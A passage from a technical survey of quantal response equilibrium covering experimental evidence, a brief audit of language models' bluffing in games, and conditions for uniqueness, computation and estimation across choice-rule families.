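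Friedman and Ward find that curved utility can account for most of the violations. This curvature isn't risk aversion in the usual sense, because payoffs were points that raised the chance of winning a fixed prize, and an expected-utility maximiser should value those points linearly. The result counts against monotonicity in the payoffs that experimenters set, and so against logit, exchangeable shocks and regular rules applied to those payoffs. All of these could still be right if the modeller used the subjects' own valuation of the points.

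The curvature of utility seems to vary by experiment. It matters in this experiment and in the 2003 matching pennies study, but hardly at all in the card games, and in Vienna only at the highest prizes. A researcher who tests monotonicity should therefore choose games in which linear and moderately curved utility rank the actions the same way.

Errors in beliefs differed between the two roles. Row's choices were fairly close to 50-50 at every X, but Column expected Row to play Up nearly always when X was large and Down nearly always when it was small. Row players seem to have anticipated this mistake and allowed for it. They also showed more sophisticated beliefs than Column players in a separate set of games, which were the same for everyone and could be solved by eliminating dominated actions. Since the experimenters assigned roles at random, Friedman and Ward conclude that playing the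 more complicated role had made people think harder about their opponents.

This complicates the explanation based on complexity. People in the easier role may choose more accurately given their beliefs but form worse beliefs. A model with one precision per player cannot separate the two effects.

Friedman and Ward compared the importance of noise in actions and noise in beliefs by removing each in turn. They first calculated how often subjects would have chosen each action if they had always chosen the best one given their stated beliefs. They then calculated the choices that an estimated quantal response would have produced with correct beliefs. Neither calculation matched the data well. Noise in actions mattered more for Row, and noise in beliefs mattered more for Column.

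Subjects may report their beliefs imperfectly, although Friedman and Ward argue that, under mild assumptions, the true beliefs are noisy too. A more important limitation is that subjects received no feedback. Players who see the results of many rounds can correct their expectations, so this experiment is weaker evidence about the experienced players in Selten and Chmura's games. Rogers and colleagues found evidence in some of their own experiments that players underestimate how skilled others are, but in most of the games they tested, models with and without this error fitted about equally well.

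### Language models

Studies of language models often fit a λ to each model without checking whether a quantal response describes its choices. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) does check this, using 1,855 games played by seven models, some of them now well behind the current ones. In its bluffing game, each player draws a number from 1 to 6, claims a number at least as high, and decides which of the opponent's claims to challenge.

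In the computed equilibrium, players who draw 3 or less bluff two thirds of the time. The models' bluffing rates ranged from 11% to 73%. A rule that gave each model its own constant rate predicted new choices at least as well as every version of Nash equilibrium and QRE tested.

This is weak evidence against QRE in general, because Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated expected payoffs from a fixed formula for beliefs and a payoff scheme that differed from the actual game's. Their QRE could therefore fail even if the models responded smoothly to the true payoffs. They treat λ as a summary of the data, not a measure of rationality.

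Their test of wording is more informative about choice rules. Describing the game differently raised the bluffing rate of GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, from 8% to 65–67%, while Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, stayed near 59%. A rule that depends only on expected payoffs can explain the first result only if the new description also changed the model's beliefs about its opponent's play. Eliciting the models' beliefs under each description, as Friedman and Ward did with people, would help show whether the wording changed those beliefs or affected choices directly.

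## Uniqueness, computation and estimation under each family of rules

Most applications still use a logit rule that all players share, despite experimental evidence against it, usually because it is tractable. Researchers want a model with one equilibrium, an algorithm that finds it and a likelihood they can maximise. Logit makes some of this easier, but many of the results associated with it hold for smooth noise in general, and uniqueness often fails under logit too.

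### A coordination game with one or three equilibria

Take again the game in which two players each choose A or B, and both get 1 if they match and nothing otherwise. Row plays A with probability p and Column plays A with probability q, so Row gains 2q − 1 from choosing A and Column gains 2p − 1. Let x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1, which are both zero when the players flip coins. The logit conditions are then

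x = tanh(λy/2) and y = tanh(λx/2),

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that passes through zero with a slope of 1 and levels off at −1 and 1.

Both players must use the same probability. If x were larger than y, tanh(λx/2) would be larger than tanh(λy/2), which would make y larger than x. Every equilibrium therefore solves x = tanh(λx/2). As x increases from 0, the right-hand side starts with a slope of λ/2 and then flattens. If λ is 2 or less, the right-hand side stays below x, and the coin flip (x = 0) is the only solution. If λ is above 2, the right-hand side rises above x at first and then crosses it once, with a mirror-image crossing at a negative x.

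The game thus has one logit equilibrium up to λ = 2 and three above that. In each of the two new equilibria, both players favour the same action. Each player chooses it 70% of the time at λ = 2.12, 90% at λ = 2.75 and 99% at λ = 4.69.

Other payoff shocks lead to the same kind of threshold. Let F be the distribution function of the difference between a player's two shocks, and let its density f be symmetric around zero. The equilibrium condition becomes x = 2F(x) − 1, and the right-hand side has slope 2f(0) at zero. If f(0) is above 1/2, the right-hand side rises above x just to the right of zero. It never exceeds 1, so it must meet x again, and by symmetry the game has at least three equilibria. For logit, f(0) is λ/4, so the threshold is again λ = 2.

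If the two shocks are independent draws from one distribution with density g, f(0) also determines whether the equilibrium is unique. The density of their difference, f(d), is the integral of g(z)g(z + d) over z, which is largest at d = 0. So if f(0) is 1/2 or less, 2F(x) − 1 stays below x for every positive x.

| Rule | f(0) | Several equilibria if | Standard deviation of the shock difference at the threshold |
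|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | λ/4 | λ > 2 | 0.91 |
| Probit, shock difference with standard deviation v | 0.40/v | v < 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Linear, slope s | s | s > 1/2 | 0.58 |

When the standard deviation is 0.85, logit has three equilibria and probit has one. The difference is modest, because in the extra logit equilibria players choose their more likely action only 71% of the time. The linear rule changes more abruptly. At a slope of exactly 1/2, every profile with p = q is an equilibrium. Just above 1/2, the players in equilibrium either choose each action with probability 1/2 or always choose the same action.

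If the shocks are not independent, f(0) can be misleading. Suppose the absolute difference between the shocks is uniformly distributed between 0.4 and 0.6 and the difference is equally likely to favour either action, which is possible with exchangeable shocks. Then f(0) is zero, but the game has five equilibria, in which both players choose A with probability 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1.

The same thing happens in every game with two strict Nash equilibria, where any player who deviates alone does worse. Near such an equilibrium, each player's equilibrium action is better than the alternatives by a clear margin. Players who are precise enough therefore respond to nearby play by staying nearby, and Brouwer's theorem gives a QRE close to each strict equilibrium. This argument applies to any continuous rule that is close enough to best response, with or without payoff shocks.

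### A mistaken claim of uniqueness

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* proposes a learning algorithm that uses a risk-averse version of QRE in place of Nash equilibrium. It calls this equilibrium "unique by construction" and states that the noise term "guarantees a unique equilibrium at every stage". Only its weaker statement elsewhere, that the equilibrium is "commonly unique under sufficient regularity", is correct.

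The paper's stability result relies on each player's objective being strongly concave in that player's own probabilities. Each player therefore has only one best response to any given behaviour by the others, but the game can still have several equilibria, as the coordination game does.

There can be several equilibria even when players are risk-averse. In the paper's main example, a player who leans towards A acts as if the opponent were less likely to play A, multiplying the opponent's odds of A by e^(−τ(2p − 1)), where p is the player's own probability of A and τ measures risk aversion. With τ = 1 and a precision of 5, one equilibrium has both players choosing A with odds of 119 to 1. Each acts as if the other's odds were about 45 to 1, so A seems better than B by 0.956, which at this precision gives odds of 119 to 1 again. There is also a mirror-image equilibrium in which both players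 favour B, and another in which both choose A and B with equal probability.

The paper uses a coordination game, in which players get 1 for matching on one action and α for matching on the other, to show that the selected Nash equilibrium can jump when payoffs change slightly. Its own equilibrium concept has the same selection problem at high precision when α is near 1, so the stability result needs a further condition, such as enough noise.

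### General conditions for uniqueness

One sufficient condition for uniqueness applies to every family of rules. Suppose a change in a player's expected payoffs changes the choice probabilities by at most L times as much, and a change in behaviour changes expected payoffs by at most K times as much, with changes measured in Euclidean distance. If LK is below 1, each round of responses brings any two profiles closer together, so the game has exactly one QRE and repeated responses converge to it at a geometric rate.

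*Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (Wang, 2026) shows that L can be set to λ/2 for logit, whereas the standard argument used λ. The effect of payoffs on choice probabilities depends on how much a randomly chosen action's payoff change varies. This variance is largest when the player is equally likely to choose either of two actions whose payoffs move in opposite directions, and it then equals half the squared size of the change. The game therefore has a unique logit QRE if λK is below 2. Calculating K requires considering only probability changes that sum to zero, and constants added to all of a player's payoffs can be ignored. In the coordination game K is 1, so the condition guarantees uniqueness for λ below 2, which is the best possible bound for that game. The older condition guaranteed uniqueness only up to λ = 1.

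Suppose people in a network play the coordination game with each of their neighbours, choosing one action for all of them. K is then the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, which records who is connected to whom. If four people are all connected to each other, K is 3 and the condition is λ < 2/3. If one person is connected to four others who have no other links, K is 2 and the condition is λ < 1. Shukla and colleagues cite Emerson Melo, who in 2022 derived uniqueness conditions that bound players' influence on each other and applied them to network games.

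For rules that come from a cost function, L is 1/c if the cost has curvature of at least c in every direction that keeps the probabilities summing to 1. The entropy cost has curvature of at least 2/λ, which gives Wang's result. The quadratic cost (c/2) Σ P_j² has curvature of exactly c, so uniqueness holds when K is below c. The nested logit cost with the same weight η for every group has curvature of at least 2η/λ, so the condition becomes λK < 2η. Grouping similar actions makes uniqueness harder to guarantee because players choose more precisely within a group.

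These conditions can be much stricter than necessary when players have opposed interests. In matching pennies with a prize of 9, K is 6, so Wang's condition guarantees uniqueness only below λ = 1/3, although this game has a unique logit QRE at every λ. For such games, *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Yu, Salfity and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition that does not depend on λ. It puts all players' costs into one matrix C and proves that the logit QRE is unique if C + Cᵀ is positive semidefinite, meaning that xᵀ(C + Cᵀ)x ≥ 0 for every vector x. In an ordinary two-player game, this requires the interaction between the players to be exactly zero-sum.

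The zero-sum case doesn't depend on logit either. Let Row's payoff be R(P, S) when Row plays P and Column plays S, and let Column's payoff be −R(P, S). If the players have strictly convex costs V(P) and W(S), Row maximises and Column minimises the same function,

R(P, S) − V(P) + W(S).

The function is strictly concave in P and strictly convex in S, so it has only one saddle point. The result also covers probit, because any full-support shock distribution with smooth choice probabilities has a cost function. It covers matching pennies with a prize of 9 too, because dividing Row's payoffs and cost by 3 makes the interaction zero-sum without changing Row's behaviour.

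Gui and Taşkesen combine the two ideas. For two players with separable costs, their condition requires the second derivative of each term of the cost to exceed half the norm of the sum of the two payoff tables. In zero-sum games this sum is zero, so any positive lower bound on the second derivative is enough. In the coordination game, the condition is c > 1 for quadratic costs, which is the exact threshold, and λ < 1 for logit, which is half the true threshold.

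### Computing an equilibrium

Turocy's path-following method traces the principal branch of logit equilibria from λ = 0. It doesn't require uniqueness, but it finds only one equilibrium at a time. If a match on A pays 1.1 in the coordination game and a match on B still pays 1, the principal branch leads to both players choosing A. Two more equilibria, in which players favour B, appear on a separate curve at about λ = 2.29, and a researcher who follows only the principal branch will miss them.

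One can trace a path in the same way for any smooth rule with a noise scale. Logit has the advantage that its equilibrium conditions, written in terms of log odds, are easy to evaluate and differentiate. With probit, the computer has to evaluate integrals at every step. If the shocks are independent normal variables, these are only one-dimensional, however many actions there are:

P_j = ∫ φ(z) Π_{k≠j} Φ(z + u_j − u_k) dz,

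where φ and Φ are the normal density and distribution function, and payoffs are in units of one shock's standard deviation. A computer can evaluate this quickly, so computation is a weak reason to prefer logit to independent probit in a small game. The difficulty is greater with correlated shocks. A seller with 101 possible prices faces 100-dimensional integrals, which researchers would normally approximate by simulation.

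When a choice rule is defined by a cost function, finding a player's response to given payoffs is a convex program, which standard software solves reliably. If the cost is separable, the problem reduces to finding one number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Under the quadratic cost, for example, the probability of each action is its payoff minus this number, divided by c, or zero if the result is negative.

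Solving for the equilibrium is not a convex problem in general, because players respond to each other. Yu and colleagues minimise the total squared distance between each player's probabilities and that player's response to the others' play. A profile where this total is zero is an equilibrium, but the algorithm could get stuck at a local minimum where the total is positive. Checking a proposed equilibrium is much easier. Shukla and colleagues show that it only requires comparing the marginal benefits of each player's actions, which takes time proportional to the number of players times the number of actions. Measuring how far a profile is from equilibrium requires solving one convex program per player.

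No choice rule makes equilibria easy to compute at every noise level. A logit player with J actions loses at most ln(J)/λ in expected payoff compared with always choosing the best action, so a logit equilibrium is an approximate Nash equilibrium when λ is large. Gui and Taşkesen note that even approximate Nash equilibria are hard to compute in general. The same difficulty should arise for any other rule that approaches best response.

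Predicting a set of outcomes avoids fixed-point equations but requires many checks. In a two-player game, each pair of payoff rankings requires two linear programs, one for each player's probabilities. There are 36 pairs with three actions per player, 14,400 with five and about 13 trillion with ten. Testing whether observed behaviour belongs to the set, however, only requires calculating the expected payoffs and sorting them.

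### Learning under other costs

Entropy regularisation, which produces the logit rule, has the strongest convergence guarantees. Gui and Taşkesen cite proofs of "linear-time convergence" to logit QRE in two-player zero-sum games, in potential games (where a single function describes all players' incentives), and in general games with heavy regularisation. These proofs rely on properties of entropy, and Gui and Taşkesen describe convergence under other QRE models as an open question.

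The contraction argument still applies, though. If LK is below 1 and players know their expected payoffs, repeated responses converge geometrically under any cost with enough curvature. Convergence remains an open question when there is less noise or players have less information.

Gui and Taşkesen prove a convergence result for their model, which includes entropy, quadratic and power-function costs. Each player keeps a running score for every action. In each round, the player adds to the score a step size times the sum of the action's expected payoff and a bonus that is larger for rarely used actions. The player then chooses probabilities based on the scores. Play converges to the equilibrium if their uniqueness condition holds and the sum of the squared step sizes becomes negligible relative to the sum of the step sizes. Gui and Taşkesen give no rate of convergence, and they assume that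 players observe the exact expected payoff of every action, including those they did not take.

Shukla and colleagues need less information and obtain a convergence rate. In their algorithm, a simulator plays the game repeatedly with the players' current probabilities and reports how often each action occurred and what it earned. After T rounds, the expected gap, a smoothed measure of how much players could still gain by changing their behaviour, is at most of order log(T)/T. But the number of plays required in round t grows as t³, so the total grows as T⁴. Reducing the gap by a factor of 10 therefore takes roughly 10,000 times as many plays. In a game with two actions per player, 1,000 rounds would require about 500 billion plays. In their experiments, Shukla and colleagues used 100 plays per round, or 100,000 in total.

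The result also depends on two assumptions about the cost. The first guarantees uniqueness and again requires λ to be below 1 in the coordination game with entropy costs. The second is that the slope of each player's objective does not change too quickly. Quadratic costs satisfy this, but entropy does not, because its slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. The theorem therefore covers entropy only if players keep every probability above a fixed minimum, which the set-up allows. Yet all the experiments use entropy. In matching pennies, the algorithm's gap was about a tenth of the next-best method's. In games with less structure, it was more stable than the alternatives but no more accurate. These results are encouraging for logit, but they don't show how well the algorithm works with other costs. The later version by Zhao and colleagues still assumes conditions that ensure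 a unique equilibrium.

### Estimating the noise

The standard way to estimate λ is to compute the equilibrium for each candidate value, calculate the likelihood of the observed choices and pick the value with the highest likelihood. This is easy with one parameter and one equilibrium. With several equilibria, the likelihood depends on which one the researcher assumes. Suppose players in the coordination game choose A 90% of the time. If the researcher assumes the coin-flip equilibrium, the fit is equally poor at every λ, so λ cannot be estimated. Assuming the equilibrium that favours A gives an estimate of 2.75.

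The two-step method avoids this choice. The researcher first uses the observed behaviour of opponents to calculate expected payoffs, then fits the choice rule to those payoffs as if each player faced an ordinary decision. In the example, A is worth 0.8 more than B, and players choose A with odds of 9 to 1, so λ is ln(9)/0.8, or 2.75. Because the researcher doesn't have to compute an equilibrium, estimation is almost as easy with probit or a cost function as with logit.

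The drawback is that sampling errors in the opponents' frequencies affect the estimate. Suppose the true frequencies in matching pennies are p = 1/4 and q = 3/4, so λ is 1.10. With 200 observations of Column's choices, the standard error of p is about 0.03. If the observed p is one standard error too high, Row's gain from Up appears to be 1.37 instead of 1, and the estimate based on Row's choices falls to 0.80. If p is one standard error too low, the estimate rises to 1.74. The estimate based on Column's choices is less affected, because Column's gain changes only a third as much when Row's frequency changes.

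Both methods also assume that the pooled data come from one equilibrium. If half of the pairs in the coordination game settle on A and half on B, the pooled frequencies are 50-50 and every expected gain appears to be zero. Neither method can then estimate λ, although the high rate of matching would reveal the problem.

### What stays unidentified when the rule is free

With two actions and additive shocks, each role in each game gives one point on the function F: the expected gain from the better action and how often players choose it. At the matching pennies outcome that logit, probit and the linear rule can all produce, both roles give the same point, F(1) = 3/4. Researchers need many payoff differences to learn the shape of F, which is why Hoelzemann and colleagues varied the prizes across games in their experiment. With three actions, the choice rule depends on two payoff differences,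 so learning its shape requires far more variation.

Players also face an identification problem. Gui and Taşkesen prove that the retailer in their model cannot learn how the errors at different prices move together, however much it experiments. This dependence can greatly affect the value of having a choice. Suppose two actions have the same average payoff and each has a shock uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Having both options instead of one adds nothing to the expected payoff if the shocks are always equal, 1/3 if they are independent and 1/2 if they are always opposite.

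A researcher who sees choices at many different payoffs can use the choice rule to recover the joint distribution of the shock differences, if that distribution stays fixed as payoffs change. The researcher can't recover any part of the shocks that all actions share. Outside the laboratory, researchers often don't know the payoffs, and then they can't separate the size of the payoffs from the size of the noise.

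### Recovering payoffs from choices

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) assumes the logit rule and uses it to infer unknown payoffs in zero-sum games. Taking logarithms of the choice probabilities turns the equilibrium conditions into linear equations in the payoffs. If the players have m and n actions, there are m + n − 2 equations but mn payoffs. For example, a game with three actions each gives four equations for nine payoffs.

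To close this gap, Liao and colleagues assume payoffs depend linearly on a smaller number of parameters. They prove that the data identify these parameters exactly when there are as many independent equations as parameters. They then estimate the choice probabilities, insert them into the equations and solve by least squares. If the condition fails, they estimate the whole set of payoffs that fit.

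The same idea works in matching pennies when only Row's prize X is unknown. Row's gain from Up is (X + 3)p − 2. If p = 1/4, q = 3/4 and λ = ln 3, the gain must be 1, so X is 9. But a researcher who wrongly assumed λ = 2 would infer a prize of 7.2.

Rules other than logit allow the same inference about payoffs. With a known cost function, the difference in marginal costs replaces the logarithm of the odds, and the equations remain linear in the payoffs. For the payoff from an action that players never take, this method gives only an upper bound. The inferred payoffs can be no more reliable than the assumed rule and noise level.

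Yu and colleagues design incentives, such as tolls that prevent collisions, by looking for costs that make a desired outcome the unique logit QRE. If the designer wants each player to choose one particular action nearly always, the designer can find these costs by solving a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem. For other goals, the designer adjusts the costs step by step and may find only a local optimum. Uniqueness is useful here because, with several equilibria, the designer would not know which one people would reach.

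### Comparing the families

In the table, K is again the strength of the interaction between players, and the last column refers to a single game.

| Family | Uniqueness | Computation | Estimation | Freedom of fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | If λK < 2, and always in zero-sum games | Closed-form choice rule; path-following | One-parameter likelihood or two-step method | A set of curves |
| Other additive shocks, such as probit | With enough noise, and in zero-sum games if the shocks have full support | One-dimensional integrals if shocks are independent, simulation if not | Two-step method is easiest | Curves if the distribution is fixed; any positive frequencies if it is free |
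| Cost functions | If K is below the curvature, and in zero-sum games if strictly convex | A convex program for each response | Two-step method; zero probabilities can rule out a likelihood | Curves if the cost is fixed; any positive frequencies if it is free |
| Regular rules | If LK < 1 | Depends on the rule | Needs many payoff differences to trace out the rule | Any positive frequencies that rank actions by expected payoff |
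| Set predictions | Not applicable, since the prediction is a set | Linear programs with two players, polynomial inequalities with more | No likelihood; distance from the set | The regular set or, with symmetry, part of it |
| Nested logit | If λK < 2η | Closed-form choice rule | Likelihood or two-step method, with groups fixed in advance | Better actions more common within each group |
| Focal logit | If λK < 2 | As for logit | Likelihood or two-step method, with focal actions fixed in advance | Any positive frequencies in two-action games if focal actions and bonuses are free |
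| Correlated QRE | Always, for given slacks | One convex program over joint outcomes | Search over slacks | Wide, with up to four slacks for three free probabilities in two-action games |
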